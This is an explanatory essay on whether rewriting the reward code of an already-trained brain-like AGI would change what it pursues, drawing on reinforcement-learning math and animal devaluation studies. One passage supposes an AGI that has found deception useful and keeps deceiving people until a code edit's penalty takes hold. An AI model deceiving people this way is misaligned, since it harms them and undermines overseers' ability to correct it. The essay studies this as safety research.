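# Whether editing innate reward code can redirect a brain-like AGI that is already trained

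## Reward code, the learned critic, and what an edit changes

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do everything human intelligence can do and that works by the same principles of learning and decision-making as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent several years working out what those principles might be. In his account, the brain runs a version of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical signal called the reward. Innate circuits in a small part of the brain compute the reward, and the rest of the brain, which is much larger, learns under its influence.

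In an AGI of this kind, programmers would design the reward function, as evolution did in animals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's announcement of the 2026 revision of his introductory series, describes a "reward function slot" in the AGI's source code, where the programmers can put whatever they want. The code in that slot is the reward code. Programmers can also replace it after the system has learned a great deal under the old version. The edit might take minutes, but whether it would change what the system pursues, and how soon, depends on how the reward code connects to everything the system has learned.

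### The design

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up over 90% of the brain by volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its adjustable parameters start out random and its early outputs are useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome. Byrnes compares these rules to what software engineers call business logic, which is code that meets a specific practical requirement, such as which form to attach to a tax return in which state. One rule might be that when the animal is under-nourished, the subsystem sends out a hunger sensation, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth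 and sensitivity to pain. The programmers of an AGI need not copy the animal's rules and could instead reward growth in a company's bank balance or the invention of a better solar cell.

The two subsystems work together in a loop, which Byrnes (2026) describes step by step in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation*. Each turn begins in the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, which contains the world model, the learned part that predicts what will happen, including the results of an action. The Thought Generator settles on one of a vast number of possible thoughts, such as a memory, a plan or an intention to stand up. Present sensory input and the world model both limit the choice, so a person at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, but they can think of eating some candy.

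The Thought Assessors then grade that thought. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, and that each learns to forecast a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. Most forecast specific bodily events, such as a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps, and Byrnes calls these forecasts visceral predictions. One assessor, the critic, estimates how good the thought is overall. Reinforcement learning researchers also call it the value function. When a person thinks of eating candy, the forecast of a sweet taste can rise even with no candy in view.

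The grades let innate rules respond to learned concepts. Innate rules can't refer to debt or soy sauce, because each brain learns such concepts for itself and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. A forecast of a sweet taste always arrives on the same signal line, so a hard-wired rule can use it. Programmers who edit reward code would face the same limit. To penalise plans to deceive people, they would first need a sensor or trained predictor to supply a signal that tracks deception. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants among the things that AGI programmers might like to install, and adds that no one knows how to implement it.

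The reward code then combines the grades with its own inputs, such as pain, hunger and taste, and produces a single overall score for the thought. Byrnes calls this score the actual valence, to distinguish it from the critic's estimate, the valence guess. The code can pass the critic's estimate through unchanged or override it when another input warrants it.

Valence acts immediately on the current thought. A thought with strongly positive valence persists, leads to follow-up thoughts and can start to control the muscles. When the valence is strongly negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another. A choice often involves several of these steps in a row. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and the thought with the better valence survives. Byrnes believes that other vertebrates also choose this way, and he cites hippocampal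 recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007) in which rats at a fork in a maze imagined first one path and then the other. Planning in this design means using the world model to propose courses of action and keeping those with good predicted outcomes.

The same valence also trains the critic by supplying the value its estimate should have had. The reward code therefore affects behaviour both immediately and through learning. In the simplest textbook agents, it affects behaviour only through learning, because the reward adjusts the agent's estimates and the agent then acts on them without using the reward again. Byrnes describes his valence signal as an odd mixture of what textbooks call reward and value. Much of the uncertainty about edits comes from that mixture, since a signal that is partly computed afresh and partly copied from an old estimate could respond to new code fully, partially or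 hardly at all.

### Stored values

A critic is useful because most moments bring no reward of their own. Walking across a room to a shelf isn't pleasant in itself, but a person will do it to get candy from the shelf. For such moments, the critic supplies stored values, which are estimates it has already learned and can reuse without working out the consequences again.

Stored values form through temporal-difference (TD) updates. After each step, the learning algorithm adds the reward that arrived to the value of the situation that followed, then moves its estimate for the previous moment slightly towards that sum. On the early trips to the shelf, only the taste of the candy has a high value. Reaching towards the shelf then gains a high value too, because something good follows it. After enough repetitions, the walk has a high value of its own, and the person may set off across the room without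 thinking of candy.

In an ordinary AI system of this type, Byrnes writes, TD learning carries information from the reward function to the value function, and planning carries it from the value function to specific actions. He warns that the brain has no such clean boundary. The ordinary case still shows the difficulty with editing reward code, because a learned value function sits between that code and the system's actions.

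### How firm the hypothesis is

The design is a hypothesis about the brain and future AGI. It does not describe today's language models, which Byrnes regards as a profoundly different class of algorithm. He presents the hypothesis as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He thinks most evolutionary psychologists would reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, as would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a kind of probabilistic program.

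A sympathetic essayist in Asterisk, who has argued since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, is also cautious, calling the theory "far from validated in its details". The essayist cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions house many special-purpose rules, but the finding could fit other theories of the brain just as well.

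The essay's evidence from songbirds is more relevant to edits. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry a teaching signal, respond to how close each sung note comes to the memorised one, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The teaching signal therefore depends on what the bird has learned and on its social situation, as well as on raw sensation. Byrnes's model needs reward circuits of this general kind, but the songbird work doesn't establish that mammals have the particular array of predictors he proposes, or that changing the innate rules would immediately alter a choice.

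### What changes when programmers edit the code

Byrnes often stresses how much depends on a few lines of reward code. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* uses AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games, as an example. Training with a reward of +1 for a win and –1 for a loss makes it better and better at winning, while training with the signs swapped makes it better and better at losing. He makes a similar point with MuZero, a later DeepMind system, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

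Both illustrations concern a reward function that is in place from the start of training. Swapping the signs in an already trained AlphaZero would not change how its network rates positions, because those ratings come from the trained weights, which the swap does not alter. Its play could still change afterward if its search reached finished games and scored them under the new rule, or if training resumed.

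The distinction also applies to brain-like AGI. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, another of Byrnes's posts, distinguishes the reward function from the learning algorithm that gradually sculpts the system's motivations to fit it. An edit replaces the reward function but does not itself change the motivations already learned. The table shows what programmers would find if they paused the system right after an edit. Its entries are inferred from the design, as any statement about such an AGI has to be.

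| Part of the system | Source of its contents | State right after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The programmers wrote it | New |
| Critic | TD updates from past valence | Unchanged, and fitted to the old code |
| Visceral predictors | Past signals about specific bodily events | Unchanged, and mostly still accurate |
| World model | Past sensory input and its regularities | Unchanged, and mostly still accurate |

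An edit makes some of these parts much less accurate than others. If the programmers change the code so that sweet tastes give no reward, candy is still sweet and the shelf is still in the same place, so the world model's predictions about both remain true. The visceral prediction of a sweet taste also remains true, unless the edit changes the reaction that the predictor forecasts. Only the value estimate is out of date. Some designs would have one more outdated part. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns to predict its immediate rewards as well as its longer-term value, and after an edit those reward predictions would also reflect the old code.

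When the programmers change the reward code, the weights of the critic and the world model stay the same at first. How does the change then affect the system's behavior, and how much further experience does that take?

Programmers will sometimes want an edit to reward code to have only a small effect. Byrnes thinks that an AGI would need an innate curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing, and that its makers could probably turn the drive off later. By then, he argues, a system working on solar cells would have learned that looking for new information helps, and would keep doing it as a means to an end. That edit depends on learned motivation outlasting the reward that first produced it, whereas an edit meant to remove a dangerous motivation depends on the motivation fading once its reward is gone.

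### Devaluation as a test

Nobody can try this on a brain-like AGI. Psychologists have long run a related test, called devaluation, on animals. They make an outcome less desirable after training and see whether behaviour aimed at that outcome changes. Revaluation is the general term for making an outcome either more or less desirable.

Suppose hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lets some of them eat their fill of another food, so that pellets are worth little to them, and returns them to the lever with the feeder disconnected. If the feeder still worked, a rat might press less because it had eaten a pellet, found it unappealing and learned from that. In this extinction test no pellets come, so any effect of the devaluation must depend on what the rats had already learned and their present state. Rats also press less when pressing stops producing food,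 so the experimenter gives the same test to a second group that is still hungry and compares the two. If the full rats press less than the hungry ones from the start, the pellets' lower value has affected their behaviour without their eating any new pellets. If both groups press equally, the simplest interpretation is that a value stored when the rats were hungry is still driving the pressing.

The same logic applies to an edit. The relevant behavior is what the system does after the edit but before it has collected any outcome under the new code.

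The parallel is imperfect because feeding a rat changes an input to its innate rules, whereas an edit changes the rules themselves. The rat's critic also receives signals of hunger and fullness. A rat that has eaten pellets in both states may therefore have learned a separate value for each, and could pass the test by using the value for its current state. An AGI's critic would have no experience under the new reward code. Experiments in which the animal is in a bodily state it has never experienced, or has never tasted the outcome in that state, are closer to an edit, so they deserve more weight.

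An edit to the reward code can change behaviour in four ways. The system can act, collect reward under the new code and correct its stored values by TD updates. It can replay records of old experience, which helps only if something rescores the old rewards under the new code. It can plan, if it judges predicted outcomes by the new code rather than falling back on stored values. Finally, the reward code can apply its new rules to the visceral predictions that a cue already triggers, which revalues the cue without new learning about the outcome.

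## How later learning overwrites stored values

An edit can reach the critic through ordinary experience, by way of the same TD updates that built its stored values. Textbooks write the update as a formula:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the present situation, V(s) is its stored value, and r is the reward that arrives. The next situation is s′, with stored value V(s′). The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts, and at 1 it counts in full. The expression in brackets is the error, which is the gap between the old estimate and the estimate implied by the reward and the next situation's value. The learning rate, α, is the share of that gap that a single update closes.

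An edit to the reward code affects this formula only through r. The update to V(s) also depends on V(s′), the critic's stored value for the next state, which still reflects the old code.

### A worked example

We can reduce the earlier example of candy on the shelf to three moments: seeing the shelf (the cue), walking to it (the approach) and eating the candy (the outcome). Suppose training has given each a stored value of +10, and the programmers then edit the reward code so that eating candy is worth −10. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1, and assume that no other reward arrives and that the system goes through the whole chain every time.

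On the first pass, the cue and the approach keep their values of 10, because each leads to something that also has a value of 10. Only the outcome's value changes, to 10 + 0.1(−10 − 10) = 8. On the second pass, the approach leads to an outcome with a value of 8, so its own value falls to 9.8. The cue's value doesn't change until the third pass, when it falls only to 9.98.

| Passes since the edit | Cue | Approach | Outcome |
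|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +8.0 |
| 7 | +9.5 | +7.0 | −0.4 |
| 17 | +5.2 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| 27 | −0.3 | −5.3 | −8.8 |

The outcome's value turns negative after 7 passes, the approach's after 17 and the cue's after 27. Each earlier step would add about ten passes, so the earliest steps stay attractive longest. A learning rate of 0.01 would make every count about ten times larger. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), attribute this kind of delay to bootstrapping, which means using the next stored value in place of the real long-run result.

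Byrnes thinks that brains avoid much of the delay. People can plan a holiday a month ahead without first taking millions of holidays, one for each fraction of a second that the value would have to move back. He thinks this is because some concepts stay active throughout. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so whatever the critic learns about that thought at the bite also applies on the bus.

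Likewise, if all three candy estimates rested on one stored value, attached to the thought of getting candy, they would turn negative together after 7 passes. The slow count would still apply to anything the system does without thinking of getting candy, such as a walk across the room that has become valuable in its own right. How quickly an edit spreads in a brain-like AGI would then depend on how much of its behaviour involves thinking about the outcome, which nobody knows in advance.

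### What the system never tries

In the worked example, the system has to eat the candy on every pass. An agent free to choose acts on the values that need correcting, so it learns about some edits much more easily than others.

The system quickly discovers when an edit has spoiled something it pursues, because the old positive value keeps sending it back. It may not notice an edit that improves something it avoids. Suppose it has learned to avoid a certain food, with a stored value of −10, and the programmers change the food's reward to +10. Seven tastes would turn the stored value positive, but the system has no reason to take even one. If it tried the food at random on one opportunity in a hundred, seven tastes would take about 700 opportunities. If it never tried anything at random, the old value would last indefinitely. Byrnes suggests that an AGI's makers could turn off its curiosity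 drive once it is competent, but the system would then make fewer of these chance discoveries.

Even the spoiled candy's stored value might not be fully corrected. After seven passes it is just below zero, and a system that can turn back at the shelf will do so. Turning back brings no reward, so the value of the walk falls from 7 towards zero but not below it, and the value of the cue follows. Unless walking itself brings negative reward, the system could keep setting out for the shelf and turning back.

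This asymmetry would cause two problems in an AGI. If programmers edited the code to penalise deception in a system that had found deception useful, the system would learn about the penalty soon enough, but only by deceiving people several more times. If they edited the code to reward asking for permission in a system that had learned to avoid asking, the edit could go a long time without teaching the system anything. The programmers could avoid both problems by arranging the relevant experiences in a controlled setting, provided they knew which experiences to arrange and the system cooperated.

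### When the critic's guess becomes its own target

The TD formula assumes that a reward signal arrives at every step, even if it is zero. Byrnes's model of the brain doesn't make this assumption, which affects what an edit can do.

The innate circuitry is in override mode when it has its own evidence about what is happening, such as a stubbed toe or the warmth of a sweater. Without such evidence, it switches to what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor" mode, and the critic's guess becomes the actual valence. For example, a cold person going upstairs to fetch a sweater keeps climbing only because the critic's guess is positive.

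Valence also trains the critic, so without an override, the critic's guess serves as its own training target. The error is V(s) − V(s), which is zero, and the stored value does not change. When the person's thoughts change, the newer guess becomes the target for the older one, so the critic's estimates move closer to each other. The critic gets new information from the reward code only when an override occurs.

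An edit therefore changes what the critic learns only if it alters an override that the system encounters. If the programmers rewrite a rule about pain but the system only encounters situations where the code passes the critic's guess through, no error arises, however different the new rule is from the old one.

How the programmers remove a reward could also make a large difference. If they set the reward for a sweet taste to zero, the candy's stored value would shrink by a tenth with each taste, from 10 to 4.8 after seven tastes and to below 1 after 22. Or they could delete the rule, so that a sweet taste no longer triggers any override. In Byrnes's model, the code would then pass the critic's old guess of +10 through unchanged, which would confirm it. Any later drift would come from the stored values of whatever the system thought about next, which are also old. Byrnes draws a similar distinction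 for Go, where one can describe an ordinary move as having zero reward or no reward signal. He points out that the distinction makes no difference in Go, because a single reward arrives at the end of the game.

Byrnes presents the two modes as a simplification and expects a real brain to use something more like a weighted average. He says he has worked through the circuit in his head but has not simulated it. A weighted average would slow the learning without stopping it. If valence were 90% the critic's guess and 10% the new reward, the error would be a tenth as large, and the spoiled candy would need 69 tastes instead of 7 before its value turned negative.

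The innate circuitry can also end a long period of deference by itself. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. It vanished after about fifteen minutes of terror and did not return. Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the brainstem eventually cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening, and that this override retrained the predictors. This is a single anecdote, and it fits the ordinary view that fear fades when the feared event doesn't occur. Still, programmers could write a similar timeout that periodically checks the critic's predictions against the current code.

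### Editing an adult

Byrnes has argued that changing a newborn's innate reward function would produce an adult with wildly different preferences. Like his AlphaZero example, this concerns reward code that is in place before the values form. An adult already has values, which influence what the adult does next.

In the worked example, both cases approach the same stored value. After n passes, the outcome's stored value is −10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ. The last term is what remains of the old training, and it falls to about 0.1 after 50 passes. With enough experience of everything that matters, an edited adult would end up with the values of a system that had the new code from birth. But the adult may avoid the experiences it needs, or the code may keep confirming the adult's old guesses. A newborn may face other obstacles, but it has no learned aversions to keep it from those experiences.

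The formula also assumes that the critic learns as readily after years of training as it did at the start. This is true of a table of numbers but may not be true of a neural network. In a 2024 Nature paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. With standard training methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until the deep networks did no better than a shallow network. The researchers found a similar decline in reinforcement learning. Zaheer Abbas and colleagues had reported in 2023 that agents that learn values lost the ability to learn good play when they cycled repeatedly through a set of Atari games. Much of the network had become inactive, so errors produced only weak corrections.

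These networks went through many changes of task, whereas an edit might be a single change after a long stable period. The results are a reason to worry about long training on changing problems, but they don't show that a mature critic would resist one edit. Dohare and colleagues also kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Programmers could go further and reset an AGI's entire critic when they make the edit. That would erase the outdated values, but also everything the critic had learned about which plans work, which the system would have to relearn.

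### Overtrained rats

If behaviour rests on stored values, it should continue for a while after the outcome has lost its worth. Christopher Adams published the classic test of this in 1982. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, stopping one group after 100 rewarded presses and another after 500. He then turned half of each group against the pellets by injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after they ate. The other half, the controls, received pellets and injections at separate times. In an extinction test, where pressing produced no pellets, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than their controls if they had been turned against the pellets. The rats with 500 pressed about as much as their controls did.

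Psychologists call behaviour that doesn't change after devaluation a habit. Daw and colleagues identify habits with stored values, which don't record which food the action brings and so can't change when that food is devalued. Many psychologists prefer to describe a habit as a direct link between a stimulus and a response, in which the lever triggers the press without any estimate of the action's value. Adams's result fits both descriptions, but the difference matters for an edit, because correcting the critic would not by itself remove a direct link.

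Daw and colleagues propose a model to explain why more training would make rats less sensitive to devaluation. In the model, the brain can choose an action by planning or by using a stored value, and it relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning does better early in training, because each new experience immediately improves every prediction that depends on it. Stored values become more reliable with practice, and they avoid the error that planning adds at each step of its calculation. In their simulations, the stored value controlled the lever press after extensive training, but entering the food magazine, which is one step from the food, stayed sensitive to devaluation. Rats have shown the same pattern, though Daw and colleagues call that evidence less persuasive. When rats had two actions that earned two different foods, both actions stayed sensitive even after extensive training.

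In 2011 *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, another modelling paper, said that researchers had replicated Adams's finding in "a lengthy series of studies". Its simulated outcome changed from +1 to −1, much like the candy above. The wider evidence from rats is less consistent. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol, and drinking alcohol beforehand reduced their pressing both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Over that time, some rats became less sensitive to the prior drinking and others more sensitive. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, the rats changed in the opposite direction to Adams's, ignoring devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions but responding to it after 16.

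Training conditions seem to matter at least as much as the length of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had to make a fixed number of presses for each reward were still sensitive to devaluation after 43 sessions. Rats trained in separate trials, each starting when the lever slid into the cage, were sensitive after one session but insensitive when tested again after six. A conspicuous signal at the start of each trial may help a habit form by giving the rat a cue to associate with pressing.

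Rats also eat more of the food during long training, which may explain part of Adams's effect. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten pellets in the less hungry state. Extended training removed this effect of prior eating, and the researchers traced the change to the extra experience of eating pellets while hungry, not to the extra pressing. Giving overtrained rats more pellets in the less hungry state restored the effect. This fits the TD picture well, since more old experience should take more new experience to outweigh.

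*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) has the same difficulty separating practice from exposure. After extensive training, rats ignored devaluation on levers that could deliver food about every 15 seconds but responded to it on levers that could deliver food about every 90 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule also received much more food, so the first experiment couldn't separate the rate of reward from the amount. When the rats could earn the foods again in a later test, those whose food had been devalued pressed much less than the others on both schedules. So the rats could learn from the devalued food once they received it, regardless of how they had behaved without it.

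### The search for the same effect in people

Researchers have had much more difficulty using longer training to produce habits in people, but Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a success in 2009. Volunteers pressed keys for snacks over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

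Other researchers could not repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to induce habits, including two with the snack task. Two further teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of training length. They noticed that most people in both groups hardly changed their pressing, and suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit, so more training had no further effect.

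In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat the food during the test, so a full volunteer could reasonably collect it for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, and trained 107 students for one day or three. They then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Both groups pressed for it much less, and the size of the drop did not differ reliably between them. The researchers classified 40 of the 52 students with three days of training as clearly sensitive to the change, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. If the extra training had strengthened a habit, the three-day group would have been less sensitive.

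They also found that students who rated the spoiled reward as more pleasant tended to change their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar but somewhat weaker relationship when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams. Some people who seemed to act from habit were therefore probably pursuing something they still liked. This doesn't show that the students had no habits, because people who are told that a reward has lost its value may respond by thinking it through. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises this concern about devaluing a reward by instruction.

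Three days may also be too short to form a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which reports success in inducing habits, notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings and with practice spread over time. But more practice within a session hasn't helped much. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, five times as many trials of avoiding an unpleasant outcome did not produce a stronger habit.

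Response-speed studies suggest that a trained tendency can be present without showing in behaviour. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) had people switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Participants with extensive practice favoured the familiar set more than those with moderate practice did, but mainly when they answered within about half a second to a second. The difference had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. Time pressure doesn't reveal habits in every task, though. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found different results in a devaluation test and a test in which people had to change which response went with which stimulus. It tested different people in each and had no briefly trained group, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

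Where the familiar response did fade within a couple of seconds, TD learning can't explain the fading, because the participants received no new reward to learn from during the extra time.

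## How planning carries a changed reward into action

Planning could explain why the familiar response faded, because it can change a choice before any new reward arrives. When a planner next considers an action whose predicted outcome has lost its appeal, it scores that action lower, no matter how often the action was rewarded before. Someone who is full after lunch can decide to skip the bakery without having to go there and find that the cakes don't appeal.

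Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) relates theories of it to the everyday psychology of belief and desire. The person believes that walking to the bakery leads to cake, but currently has no desire for cake. Devaluation changes the desire but not the belief. An edit that made sweet tastes unrewarding would also target desire. But if the planner gets the current strength of the desire from something the system learned under the old code, the edit won't have changed that strength yet.

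### Three ways to score an imagined outcome

In the example of the candy on the shelf, suppose the code is changed so that eating the candy is worth −10 instead of +10. Programmers could build the planner to run the reward code on whatever the world model predicts. The planner would predict the sweet taste, the code would score it at −10, and the system would stay where it was. Every other plan that ends in eating candy would also score badly, including plans the system has never tried. This works only if the world model describes outcomes in signals that the code can read. If the planner predicts only that the system will be holding candy, a rule about sweet tastes won't apply.

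The planner could instead use an estimate of reward, which part of the system learns during training from how much reward the code gives for eating candy. Right after the edit, the estimate is still +10, so the system sets off for the shelf, and it has to eat some candy before the estimate changes. But once the estimate falls, the score of every plan ending in candy falls with it, without the system having to relearn the values of the approach and the cue first.

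Predicting all the way to the outcome can take too long, so a planner may look only a few steps ahead and use the critic's stored value for the situation it has reached. The score of a plan is then

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here, r₁ to rₖ are the predicted rewards for the first k steps, and V(sₖ) is the stored value of the situation where the prediction stops. If the planner runs the reward code, an edit changes the r terms immediately, but V(sₖ) still reflects the old code. Suppose that from across the room the planner predicts only the walk, which has a stored value of +10. The system sets out. At the shelf, its predictions include the first bite, which the new code scores at −10, so it turns back.

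The table uses the numbers from the earlier example to show how each arrangement would score a trip to the shelf. It assumes that the system eats the candy on every trip and that the learned reward estimate, like the critic, corrects a tenth of its error each time.

| How the system scores the trip | Right after the edit | After 7 trips | After 17 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the reward code on the imagined candy | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
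| Uses a learned estimate of the candy's reward | +10.0 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| Looks as far as the walk, then uses the critic | +10.0 | +7.0 | −0.4 |
| Doesn't plan, and uses the cue's stored value | +10.0 | +9.5 | +5.2 |

Programmers could choose among these arrangements or combine them. Experimenters can find out which one an animal uses by changing its hunger or thirst after training, which alters what its innate circuits reward. An animal that ran its innate evaluation on imagined food would change its choices as soon as its state changed. An animal that used a learned estimate would first have to taste the food in the new state, but it wouldn't have to repeat the action that earns it. An animal that relied on a stored value for some earlier step would have to repeat the action as well.

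### Rats that knew what the lever was for

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, showed that rats can take into account what an action produces. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In an extinction test, where pressing produced no food, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the controls.

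Both groups had come to dislike a food from training, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the control group disliked the free food about as much as the other group disliked the lever food. The rats must therefore have learned which food the lever produced, so they weren't pressing from habit alone.

The experiment doesn't show where the food's new value came from. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the rats ate less of the food over several pairings with illness. So the rats tasted the food again after it first made them ill, and could have learned its new value then.

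In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson separated the effect of illness from the effect of re-tasting. They trained thirsty rats to press for sugar water in a single session and made them ill once. The rats pressed less only if they tasted the sugar water again before the test. If the illness had simply taught them that sugar water leads to sickness, one pairing should have been enough. The researchers concluded that devaluation by illness takes two steps. First, the illness leaves the animal liable to feel disgust at the taste. Then the animal has to taste the food again to learn that it finds the taste disgusting. Psychologists call this second step incentive learning.

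### Trained hungry, tested thirsty

Other experiments change the animal's bodily state instead of making it ill, which is closer to editing its reward code. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes experiments of this kind by Dickinson and Dawson, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar water or food pellets, and to pull a chain for the other. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them with neither reward available. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, so rats that took their thirst into account should have favoured the action that had earned sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, it made no difference which reward the lever had produced.

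Lopez and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a decrease in thirst. For six days, 32 rats alternated between thirsty days and days with unlimited water. Half tried a flavoured drink on their thirsty days and half on the other days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the extinction test, the researchers gave half of each group unlimited water.

Rats that were no longer thirsty because they had unlimited water, and had earlier tried the drink in that state, pressed the lever 40% as often as in their last training session. Rats that were no longer thirsty but had only ever had the drink when thirsty pressed 107% as often. That was, if anything, more than the rats that were still thirsty (53% and 66%), but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. Each group had only eight rats, but the reduction in the group that had tried the drink when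 not thirsty was reliable. When the lever started delivering the drink again, the rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their training, whether or not they had tried the drink in that state before.

The cage might have reminded the rats of the drink and made them more or less eager to press. Lopez and colleagues tested this by giving another 36 rats two drinks, one when thirsty and the other when not. Each rat then learned, while thirsty, to press the lever for one drink and pull a chain for the other. When later tested without thirst, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. The cage was equally associated with both drinks, so the rats must have used what they knew about which action earned which drink.

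The rats appear to have learned what each drink was worth in each bodily state, and used that value later when an action called the drink to mind. These results are hard to reconcile with a planner that runs the innate evaluation on an imagined drink, because the loss of thirst should then have reduced pressing without any special experience. Stored values for pressing can't explain the results either, because the rats tried the drinks in a separate room before they learned to press, so those sessions gave them no value for pressing.

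Brain damage provides some further evidence that the value comes from memory. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to this part of the cortex, which is involved in taste, learned to press levers and pull chains normally. Letting them eat their fill of a food had less effect than usual on the action that earned it, but only in an extinction test, where the action no longer produced food. This would make sense if the rats could still respond to the food's low value when they tasted it but had trouble remembering it beforehand.

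### The lever and the flap

After pressing the lever, the rats had to push open a flap to reach the food, and this second action adjusted to their hunger without their re-tasting the food in their new state. Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing but didn't go through the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The full rats resemble the candy planner that sets out across the room and turns back at the shelf.

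The flap was next to the food, so the rats may have smelled the food. To test whether an action's closeness to the food in the sequence mattered, Balleine and his collaborators removed the flap in 1995 and required two actions in order, such as pressing the lever and then pulling the chain. Full rats performed the second action less than hungry rats did, but performed the first just as often. Full rats that had already eaten the pellets while full performed the first action less too.

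The 2005 paper reports the same pattern with illness. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for water, then gave them one session in which the sequence earned sugar water. They injected half the rats with lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar water. The next day, with no drink available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

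In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection straight away. The researchers then removed the lever and chain and gave half the rats thirty drops of sugar water each and the other half plain water. In the test that followed, the rats that had re-tasted the sugar water performed the first action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the second. The rats performed neither action during the re-tasting, so they could not have passed a new value back from the sugar water to the first action one step at a time. The re-tasting still reduced that action, as we would expect if the rats looked up a learned value for the sugar water.

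Robert Rescorla's experiments in the early 1990s seemed to show that re-tasting was unnecessary. He trained hungry rats to perform two actions, each for a different food, then paired one food with illness once. The rats then favoured the other action without tasting that food again. His apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was his rats' last step before reaching the food. Balleine and colleagues think this explains the disagreement, because lever pressing became directly sensitive to hunger in their own apparatus once they removed the flap.

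Dickinson has described having a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. This is one person's anecdote, but it separates the two steps clearly. The illness had already changed his reaction to watermelon when he walked across town to get some.

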